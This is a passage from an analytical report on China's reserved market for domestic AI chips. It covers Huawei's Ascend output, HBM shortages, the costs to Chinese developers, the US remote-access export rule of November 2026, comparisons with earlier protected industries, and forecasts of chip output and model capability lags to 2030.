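Changes in access to foreign memory could have a much larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million. Epoch AI calls this implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price. But if Washington relaxed its HBM controls, Chinese companies could buy the memory openly, and SMIC's supply of dies might then become the limit.

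Huawei could also make more chips with slower memory. Its published plans include no such chips after the 950, but the plans could change if CXMT's yields stay low. These chips would suit fewer kinds of work, so measuring them in H100e would overstate their value to developers.

### The 2030s

The case for reserved demand is stronger over a longer period, because memory makers and toolmakers have time to respond to it. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100e a year, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That is still less than Nvidia's output in 2026, and 12–18% of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028.

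This is a very rough estimate. Huawei has not published specifications for the Ascend 980, the chip used in the calculation, so Epoch AI assumes that performance keeps doubling with each generation. By some estimates, China's DRAM capacity at the end of 2030 will be 1.4 million wafers a month, 30% below the optimistic figure.

Huawei's main plan for making better chips without EUV is to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and expects to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031 it hopes two 5-nanometre-class layers will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process, though power efficiency, yield and cost would be worse. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips made with a much finer process in 2028.

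Stacking large dies is difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole chip. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks made from small phone dies would work, compared with only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. These figures assume that Huawei stacks dies without testing them first. Machines that pick out tested dies and bond them already exist, and the United States does not restrict their sale to China, so the loss could be much smaller. Heat and power delivery would still be harder to manage in a large AI chip than in a phone.

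Huawei's plan may therefore depend on foreign bonding machines that future export controls could cut off. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese toolmakers are developing substitutes, but Tavenner finds that these companies lost market share in assembly, testing and packaging equipment in 2025. China might do better to reserve demand for domestic packaging tools than to add orders for Ascend chips that Huawei cannot make.

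Reserving demand for domestic suppliers could plausibly bring forward Chinese memory and some factory tools by a few years. But US controls already give Chinese suppliers much of the same protection, so China's own policy would account for only part of any gain. The policy matters most where foreign companies can still sell, because Chinese factories would otherwise have less reason to try a local machine. It matters less for EUV, since SMIC and others would buy a working Chinese EUV machine without any government order. Progress on EUV depends much more on years of engineering than on guaranteed customers.

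## What domestic chips cost Chinese AI developers

Reserving orders for Chinese chipmakers will probably add few chips before about 2029, but it immediately burdens the developers who have to use those chips. They get less computing power from each chip, use more electricity, spend engineers' time on software problems and wait longer for delivery.

US export controls are responsible for part of this burden. Nvidia cannot legally sell its best chips in China, so a Chinese developer's alternative to an Ascend is usually an H200, a weaker Nvidia card or a chip rented abroad. Beijing's policy is responsible only for the difference between the Ascend and the best chip the developer could otherwise have used.

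### More chips for the same job

Developers rarely get a chip's full speed. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a job really uses, and it depends heavily on software. The number of Chinese chips needed to replace a group of H100s is roughly

Chinese chips = H100s × (1 ÷ H100e per Chinese chip) × (utilisation on H100s ÷ utilisation on Chinese chips)

The Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100. Suppose a job runs on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and weaker software limits the Ascends to 30% (both utilisation figures are invented). The developer then needs about 2,700 Ascends for the same job. If better software raised their utilisation to 40%, the developer would need 2,000, a quarter fewer, with no increase in chip production.

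Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but both chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend is therefore much better value for work limited by memory bandwidth than for work limited by arithmetic.

Nvidia chips cost far more inside China, however. A Chinese university's purchasing record listed an H200 at $64,000 in October 2026. That sum would buy three of Huawei's 950DTs, which together have about 1.5 times the H200's rated arithmetic performance. If Huawei charged 50% more, it would still buy two, which would roughly match the H200's rated performance. But H200s are so expensive in China partly because Beijing has kept most of them out, so this comparison hardly shows that protection saves developers money.

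Provincial electricity subsidies reduce what developers pay for the extra power that domestic chips use. Where a subsidy covers half the bill, it cancels the extra electricity cost of a chip that needs twice the power for the same work. The state pays that cost instead, and the grid still has to supply the power.

Developers cannot make up for late chip deliveries by writing better software. When they wait more than a year for the latest chip, a newer one is out by the time they install it. Reserving the market for domestic chips lengthens the wait because it sends more buyers to factories that are already short of parts.

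### Engineers' time

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives the clearest account of the software problems. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One graded other models' answers to safety questions, and the other answered questions about images.

Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's plug-in for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and switch off several features meant to increase speed. Some faults crashed the program immediately. A worse one silently corrupted the model's output when Yu split the model into two stages on different chips. The chips also sometimes failed with low-level errors under sustained load, and the affected process had to restart.

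After the repairs, the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores, so the chips could run it correctly. Yu expects other users to face the same limitations. That is plausible for the hardware faults. But several of the twelve changes dealt with image inputs or with splitting the model into stages, and the plug-in's developers had mainly tested text models in a single stage, so a company running a standard text model would probably have less trouble. Yu also studied only one machine and did not compare it with Nvidia chips doing the same work.

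Other Chinese chips have similar problems. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 of Hygon's K100 chips, which together have roughly the 16-bit computing power of 44 H100s. Some basic operations gave inaccurate results or did not support the backward pass, the training step that computes how to adjust the model's weights. The developers fixed these operations with help from engineers at the supplier, Sugon.

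Chinese practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 also described engineering time as a major cost (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Salaries are probably the smaller part of that cost. If 50 engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, spent six months moving a company's code to 10,000 Ascends, their pay would come to $5 million, compared with $200 million for the chips at Epoch AI's assumed price. The company would lose more if its next model came out six months late, or if those engineers would otherwise have improved the model itself.

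### Training on Chinese chips

Training is the harder test for domestic chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek is not the source of this account, which does not establish whether the chips, the connections between them or the software caused the failure.

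By 2026 other developers had better results.

| Model | Who trained it | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | DeepSeek, with Huawei engineers | Ascend | No completed run |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | Shenzhen researchers and Huawei | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training of a finished model |
| LongCat-2.0 (1.6 trillion parameters) | Meituan | Chinese chips | Complete model |
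| Xing 4 (285 billion parameters) | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pretraining |

Pretraining builds a model's general abilities from a huge amount of text, and post-training refines its behaviour. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a local team had post-trained all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters on domestic chips. 金融界 (2026) reports utilisation above 30% in *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型*, and James (2026) puts the cluster at 1,000 chips in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Without a figure for the same work on Nvidia chips, it is hard to know how much performance the team lost. The project also started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek can now pretrain a model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

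LongCat-2.0 is stronger evidence. Meituan, a food delivery company, released it at the end of June. Shen (2026) describes it as China's biggest AI model trained on local chips and compares its size and million-token context window with those of DeepSeek's latest flagship. Udinmwen (2026) reports that it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks and credits Huawei's chips. Coding benchmarks cover only part of what a model can do, but LongCat-2.0 makes it hard to argue that Chinese chips cannot train large, capable models at all.

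*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom's engineers changed a model to suit the Ascend 910C chip. The chip is fast at multiplying matrices, which is most of the computation in a language model, but relatively slow at other arithmetic and at moving data to and from memory. Every layer of a model adds some of these slower operations, so the engineers chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10%. They also kept most of the heavy communication within groups of closely connected chips. In a test with 1,024 chips and very long texts, this made training about 14.5% faster than a standard method.

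The 8,192 chips used for pretraining have about as much computing power as 6,500 H100s, while frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, most of them more powerful. China Telecom has shown that thousands of Ascend chips can work together, but has not yet shown this at frontier scale. It has released a 29-billion-parameter version of Xing 4, trained entirely on Ascend, and is training a model with about a trillion parameters.

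Chinese frontier laboratories have mostly avoided using domestic chips for their most demanding work. Practitioners told Graylin that they still trained frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, through partners outside China. Zhipu is a partial exception because it trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Running a finished model

Chinese chips have done better at inference than at training, a contrast Feng (2026) also draws in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. A large training run keeps thousands of chips synchronized for weeks, so one faulty chip can hold up all the others. A company can serve a model by running many separate copies, and when a fault stopped one of Yu's services, it affected only one machine. Inference also needs no backward pass, so the chipmaker has fewer operations to implement correctly.

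But a chip that runs a model reliably may still be expensive to use. Graylin and colleagues point out that linking thousands of weak chips helps much more with training speed than with the cost of each token a model produces. Epoch AI's prices suggest a smaller cost penalty, because the Ascend matches the B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model writes its answer. Both could be right, since Epoch AI's comparison covers the price of the chip but not the extra networking and electricity.

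Protection would therefore burden developers least if it steered inference to Chinese chips and let them keep training on Nvidia's. Chinese officials reportedly had a similar policy in mind when they considered allowing limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 for training.

### Can captive users improve the chips?

Defenders of reserved demand can argue that these difficulties help Huawei improve its products, since demanding users expose faults for it to fix. In Epoch AI's version of the argument, the feedback improves chip design as well as software. Nvidia works closely with frontier laboratories, so it learns early what their next models will need and can design its chips accordingly. Chinese laboratories could give Huawei the same early information. They may share more than their American rivals do, because many of them publish their models anyway and want China to have its own supply of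 computing power.

If this feedback is working, the same model should run faster on the same chip with each new version of Huawei's software, and new users should need fewer repairs. Fixes made for one customer should soon reach the others. The evidence would be even stronger if a laboratory with dependable access to Nvidia chips chose Ascend for its main training run.

So far there is some evidence that Huawei and its users are solving problems together, but little evidence that the solutions accumulate. Huawei's staff worked on the Shenzhen project, which made key training operations 14% more efficient. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes Huawei engineers and the start-up MiniMax adapting their software to each other. Huawei also contributed the mechanism that lets vLLM work with plug-ins for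 different chips, so improvements to its own plug-in can reach many customers. Yet in July 2026 Yu still had to make twelve repairs to that plug-in.

DeepSeek's failed run and LongCat-2.0 involved different teams and different models, so the apparent progress between them could reflect Meituan's engineering as much as Huawei's. Much of China Telecom's gain came from fitting its model to the chip, which does not make the chip better for a developer with a different model design. Developers' feedback is also split between chip suppliers. Hygon's chips use different software from Huawei's, so the repairs for JuZhou did not help Ascend users.

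Reserving demand for domestic chips helps only if it brings in users who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. China Telecom had invested in Ascend over several earlier generations of models, so the November 2025 order on state-funded data centres cannot explain its choice, though as a state-owned company it may have felt pressure to buy Chinese chips before then. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, found more Chinese laboratories experimenting with domestic chips for the earlier phases of training. But the leading laboratories are likely to move slowly. Paul Triolo, who also reported from the Shanghai conference, expects Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot to begin with inference and post-training, and to move their main pretraining only once the Ascend 950 has proved reliable, or if Nvidia chips become too hard or too risky to get.

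### Renting computing power abroad

Renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres has been the main way around these problems, because it needs no import approval from Beijing and was mostly outside US controls until November 2026. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power. Kok and colleagues also cite a projection that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made before the US government acted. It put the computing power available to Chinese firms abroad at about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. That increase would be twice the computing power of all the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

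The 30% share probably understates how much developers rely on renting, because they use the best foreign chips for their most difficult training.

If 1 million H100e is 30% of the total, Chinese firms have about 3.3 million H100e. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add about 18%, a rough measure of the computing power that Beijing withheld from its own developers through its import policy. This figure combines estimates from different organisations, and the size of the stockpile is doubtful. Still, it suggests a substantial loss of computing power that developers could bear as long as they could keep renting.

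### The US rule of November 2026

The US government then moved to close this route. Reports give different dates for the new rule because it was announced, filed and published on different days. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, announced it in a press release dated 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and filed it for public inspection on 16 November. The agency's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

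The rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Officials review applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

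According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Shenzhen post-training cluster, at about 800 H100e, would have been slightly above it. Small projects can therefore continue without a licence, but frontier training cannot. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between sites.

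Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they risk future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which the US government considers chips likely to be diverted to China. American companies there are exempt if the exporters meet reporting requirements. The restriction on remote access exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

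Chinese companies reacted within days. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba said on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad, but it was still assessing the consequences, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for expanding data centres.

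Suppliers and lenders also reacted. Kok and colleagues report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

Chinese developers may still have access to some of the 1 million H100e they could rent, since some data centres may get licences and some customers will stay below the threshold. But the rule makes Beijing's policy hurt them more, because a developer who cannot rent Nvidia chips abroad has a much greater need for H200s at home. Beijing could make up for over half of even a complete loss by letting in the H200s from Hong Kong, if there really are 600,000 of them.

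The rule may also improve Huawei's software more than Chinese purchasing orders have, because it pushes the most demanding laboratories towards Ascend chips, and their feedback is the most useful.

### Large platforms and start-ups

Start-ups probably have the most to lose. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank Investment Banking Group, thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed because they invested early in Chinese data centres and hardware. The start-ups Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these companies, which are also their rivals.

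MiniMax was already short of computing power. At an event on 6 December, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it. The admission is fairly believable because it was reported by Chi and Xu, whose article otherwise celebrates Chinese chips, though a founder may have other reasons to blame a shortage for a disappointing model. Yan also said that the shortage had led MiniMax to redesign its system, which made the model 55 times as efficient as it had been two months earlier. That figure comes from the company and does not show how capable the model is.

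The large platforms may lose more computing power in absolute terms because they rent more of it, but they can spread the loss over many products. ByteDance and Alibaba also benefit from the exemption for recommender systems, which does little for a company that only builds language models. Alibaba designs its own AI chips too, so it gains as a supplier from some of the protection that costs it money as a developer.

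A developer's importance to the government does not guarantee it priority access to chips. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, but it still faces a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

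## What the cases share and what they predict for AI hardware

Protection hurts Chinese AI developers now and will benefit them only if Chinese chips become better and more plentiful. Earlier protected industries offer some guidance on how likely that is, although none closely resembles China's AI chip industry.

| | Japan: memory chips | South Korea: memory chips | Taiwan: foundries | Brazil: small computers | China: car batteries | China: AI chips |
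|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | Costs 6–15% higher | Large; no DRAM before 1983 | Large; began with a pilot plant | About 4 years; prices 87% higher | Costs 36% higher | About 4 years |
| Speed of the frontier | New generation every 3–5 years | New generation every 3–5 years | Chips twice as capable about every 18 months | Prices fell more than 28% a year | Costs fell about 20% a year | New Nvidia generation about every 2 years |
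| Foreign technology | Licences | Licences, machines, US offices | Licence from RCA, then machines | Limited by Brazil itself | Machines and materials | Limited by the US and its allies |
| Main constraint on producers | Sales volume | Money, then customers | Know-how, then money | Foreign designs, cheap parts | Orders and experience | HBM |
| Home demand | Large | Small | Small | Medium | World's largest | Very large |
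| Rivalry at home | Five makers | Three or four groups | Few firms | Ten main makers | Dozens, led by two | Huawei and several smaller firms |
| Exports | Large | Most of revenue | Large | Almost none | Small at first | Very few |
| End of protection | Formal barriers fell in the mid-1970s | Market stayed mostly open | No reserved market | Early 1990s | 2019 | No date set |
| Result | About 75% of world DRAM by 1986 | About 40% of world DRAM by 1996 | About 59% of outsourced wafers | Stayed 3–5 years behind | Almost 80% of world output by 2024 | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's computing power |

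The gaps are the earliest good measurements. Brazil's dates from 1984–85, when protection was already seven years old.

### What the successes had in common

In all four successes, producers could buy foreign machines, and the chipmakers could also license foreign technology. The producers made the part of the product that was improving fastest, such as the memory die or the battery cell, whereas Brazilian firms assembled computers around foreign processor designs. The successful producers also won foreign customers who were free to buy elsewhere. Exports are weaker evidence than the other two conditions because they are partly a result of success.

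South Korea and Taiwan succeeded without a large home market, so market size does not distinguish the successes from Brazil's failure. Rivalry and room to grow do not distinguish them either. Brazilian firms had both, and they fell behind even though they raised their microcomputer output about 300-fold in six years. South Korea and Taiwan also started far behind, so a small starting gap isn't essential, at least for a country that can license the technology it lacks.

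These comparisons cannot show which condition mattered most. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, but only five cases are finished. Brazil's lack of foreign designs, its expensive parts and its captive customers all came from the same policy, so its case cannot show how much each one mattered. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies that drew on the same American industry. The cases are even weaker evidence about reserved demand, because South Korea and Taiwan hardly reserved their chip markets.

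Successes also attract more research than failures. Suppose 40 countries protect an industry and four succeed. If economists study all four successes and only one of the failures, protection appears to work 80% of the time, although the true rate is 10%. Goldberg and colleagues mention Israel, which has a smaller share of the chip market, and India, which is still trying to enter it, but their detailed history concentrates on the countries that reached the frontier and on China.

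Comparing industries within China avoids some of this problem, because it includes industries with disappointing results. CSIS finds that China advanced fastest in solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States applied no export controls. Foreign firms sometimes helped directly. Local suppliers provided more than 95% of the parts in Tesla's Shanghai factory, and many of them now also supply its competitors. But chipmaking equipment is also much harder to make than solar equipment, and CSIS thinks complexity predicts China's progress better than export controls do.

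### Soviet computers as a partial test

Unlike the five finished cases, Soviet computing faced a technology leader that was trying to stop it. The planned economy gave Soviet producers most of their home market, while the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced computers. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, part of a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, compares the first commercial installation of American computers with the first industrial production of similar Soviet ones.

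| American computer | Soviet counterpart | Soviet production began | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 | Ural 1 | 1955 | 1 |
| IBM 702 | Ural 4 | 1962 | 7 |
| IBM 1620 | Nairi 1 | 1964 | 4 |
| IBM 7094 | BESM-6 | 1966 | 4 |
| IBM 360 series | ES series | 1972–73 | 6–8 |

The Soviet Union started close to the frontier and then fell several years behind. With five East European countries, it developed the ES series, also called Ryad, as a functional copy of IBM's machines. Designing the computers, putting them into production and adapting IBM's software to them took the group as long as IBM took to create the originals. Copying a proven design reduced the risk but apparently saved no time. According to a commentary in Asia Times, Soviet electronics were at least seven years behind by the mid-1980s.

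The embargo was only one cause of the Soviet lag in computing. Soviet organisations bought about $150 million of Western computers between 1972 and 1977, but the 1979 study records only one order for a factory, a Japanese plant for making computer memory. Export controls and Western firms' commercial interests therefore blocked manufacturing know-how more effectively than finished machines. Soviet managers also earned rewards for quantity, so they avoided new products, and computer designers rarely worked with users. Chan (2015), in *Fallen Behind*, blames the state-run system. The historian Chris Miller, on Big Think, points to the lack of a large civilian market and of global supply chains, and to the decision to copy.

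The Soviet record is probably too pessimistic a guide to China's prospects, because China has the civilian market that the Soviet Union lacked, and its chip designers compete for customers who complain about poor products. Still, the Soviet Union showed that a large state can keep producing usable equivalents of foreign technology for decades without catching up. Epoch AI expects a similar pattern for Huawei until at least 2030, with its chips three to four years behind Nvidia's.

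China's own history suggests that access to foreign products is not enough either. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* recounts that the United States gave China access to advanced technology in 1983 while still restricting the Soviet Union's. Four decades later, China had not reached the frontier in any part of chipmaking.

### How Chinese AI chips compare

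Huawei is gaining on Nvidia in the number of chips it makes. By Epoch AI's estimates, its output was 18% of Nvidia's unit sales in 2025 and will be about a quarter in 2026, which should help Huawei and its suppliers learn. But Huawei is falling further behind in computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts its output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

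China differs most from the successful cases in its access to foreign technology. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. One smuggler attaches HBM to nearly useless processors, because US rules apply to such a package based on its processor. Workshops in China then melt the solder and remove the memory, often cracking it. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. If it is right, Huawei gets more chips this way, but China learns much less than Samsung did from the memory designs it licensed.

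However, China can still buy most of the machines needed to bond stacked dies, and Huawei gets practice from making stacked phone chips, which sell in the tens of millions. Neither depends on reserved demand for AI chips.

The other serious weakness is limited room to expand. No Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). The best sign of progress is a memory design with twice as many data connections as the current HBM4 standard (*Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, Faisal, 2026). Huawei plans to present it in February 2027, but a conference paper does not show that anyone can manufacture the design cheaply.

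Chinese demand is easily large enough to support an industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in a year, and cites a forecast that the Chinese market will reach $67 billion by 2030. But extra demand currently raises prices more than output. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that the 950DT card now costs more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. That is nearly twice the price Epoch AI assumed.

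Some of that money goes to smugglers. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan says one unit of HBM3E costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the memory for a four-stack version of the 950DT would cost about $16,000, more than 40% of what the card costs. Higher chip prices help CXMT build factories only to the extent that Huawei buys from CXMT.

Several Chinese designers compete with Huawei, which gives buyers some choice. But they all need the same scarce memory, so a new rival can take supply from Huawei without raising national chip output. Exports have so far put little pressure on Chinese firms to improve. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, but Huawei has little to sell abroad while it cannot meet demand at home. Beijing has also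 not set an end date for protection.

China therefore has a large market and competing domestic firms, but these did not distinguish the successes from Brazil. Unlike Brazil, it designs and makes its own processors. It lacks the easy access to foreign know-how and machines that all four successes had.

### A forecast for 2028 and 2030

The forecast below assumes that US controls stay about as strict as in late 2026. The ranges are judgements, meant to contain the true figure about four times in five.

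| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of all Chinese makers (million H100e a year) | 2.5 (1 to 6) | 8 (3 to 20) |
| Best Chinese chip in mass production (H100e) | 1 (0.5 to 2) | 3 (1.5 to 5) |
| Change in output due to reservation (D compared with B) | +3% (−5% to +15%) | +12% (−5% to +35%) |
| Chance that reservation raises output by more than 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Chance that it changes output by 5% or less | 50% | 25% |
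| Chance that it lowers output by more than 5% | 10% | 10% |

The 2028 figure starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM. Other Chinese designers would get about a third of the HBM supply, enough for another half a million if they used it as efficiently as Huawei. Chips with smuggled or slower memory could add roughly a million more, since Huawei gets about 0.4 million H100e from such chips in 2026 and its next generation of chips should be twice as powerful.

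Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold, but it also considers tenfold growth at CXMT reasonable. If all Chinese HBM production grew tenfold, Huawei would make about 7–10 million H100 equivalents instead of 12–18 million. Other designers' chips would raise the total and delays in memory or Ascend chips would lower it, so 8 million for all Chinese makers is a sensible middle estimate. That is about 8% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

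New Chinese lithography machines are unlikely to change these figures much. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to suggest that China will reach commercial-scale EUV in the late 2030s. Chinese DUV machines will probably come sooner, but to affect the figures, factories would have to install many of them and get them working reliably before 2030.

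### The effect of reservation alone

Output in 2028 would probably be nearly the same in situation D (US controls and a reserved market) as in situation B (US controls alone), because memory would be scarce in both.

A positive effect is more likely by 2030, once suppliers have had time to expand, but a 12% increase is still small. The central forecast grows by about 79% a year between 2028 and 2030, so a 12% increase equals just over two months of growth, and 35%, the top of the range, equals about six months. The battery whitelist also had a modest effect, even though battery makers could buy the inputs they needed.

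The effect could be larger if Nvidia would otherwise win back many customers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. CFR estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If Washington allowed sales on that scale every year and China didn't reserve part of its market for domestic chips, some Ascends might go unsold and CXMT might cancel new HBM lines. Protection could also help Chinese tool and memory makers more after 2030, perhaps moving them ahead by a year or more, because those industries learn slowly.

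Reservation could instead slow the industry. Weak chip designers that would have lost to Nvidia may survive and use up HBM that Huawei would have used better. A strict quota for Chinese-made factory machines could also lower yields. Neither danger seems likely to outweigh the benefits, because Huawei still gets most of the HBM and factories can usually reject a bad machine.

US controls on HBM have a much larger effect than reservation. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had plentiful memory. Even half that number would provide about 2 million H100e, more than twice Huawei's estimated output that year. Removing every US control would have a less certain effect, because Chinese buyers could then also buy Nvidia's best chips. Reservation would matter far more then, since Huawei would have the parts to expand but would also face a much stronger rival.

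### Evidence that would change the forecast

The Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will provide an early test of the 2028 estimate. The estimate should rise, perhaps to 4 million H100e, if most of the chips use Chinese HBM, and fall towards 1.5 million if customers still have to find their own memory. If CXMT's yield rises from the reported 20–30% to above 50% by the end of 2027, the 2030 estimate would also look too low.

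The H200s waiting in Hong Kong could provide the best evidence about the effect of reservation itself. If Beijing let them all in and Ascend prices and waiting times hardly changed, that would mean reservation had been adding little to Chinese output. If buyers instead cancelled Ascend orders and CXMT's new HBM lines were delayed, that would suggest reservation had been adding much more than 12%.

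## How a reserved chip market changes the timing of AI capabilities

China's reserved market leaves its developers with fewer foreign chips now and might add about 12% to Chinese chip output in 2030. The two effects are easier to compare as changes in the capability lag, measured in months.

### From a compute gap to a time lag

Suppose the leading developer's training compute grows g-fold every year, and a follower has a fraction f of it. The leader had only that much some time ago. If compute alone determined capability, the follower would be that far behind:

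lag in years = ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ ln(g)

If compute grows fourfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about 1.7 years. Better algorithms shorten the lag if both developers can use them, because the follower trains with today's methods, which the leader lacked when it had that little compute. If algorithms triple what a unit of compute achieves each year, effective compute grows 12-fold annually and the lag falls to about 11 months.

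Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. The table uses that rate and keeps the assumed tripling from algorithms.

| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag from compute alone (5-fold growth) | Lag with shared algorithms (15-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 1/5 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1/10 | 17 months | 10 months |
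| 1/16 | 21 months | 12 months |

Two rough comparisons put China's compute at about 1/16 of America's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while the main American cloud companies owned about 80%. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in November 2025, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. At this ratio, the formula predicts that Chinese models will trail by 12 to 21 months.

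If the leaders' training compute grew more slowly, the same compute gap would put a follower further behind in time. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about 22 months behind on compute alone, instead of 17.

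### How far behind Chinese models are

The measured lag between the best Chinese and American models is much shorter, averaging seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025 and ranging from four to 14. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it finds when the leading American model was last at the best Chinese model's level, treating scores within one point as equal. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored about 145, a level the American frontier had passed in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3.

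More recent estimates of the lag range from two to eight months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this roughly compares China with the United States. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later tested a model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

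| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Best open-weight models (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | April 2026 | About 2 months |
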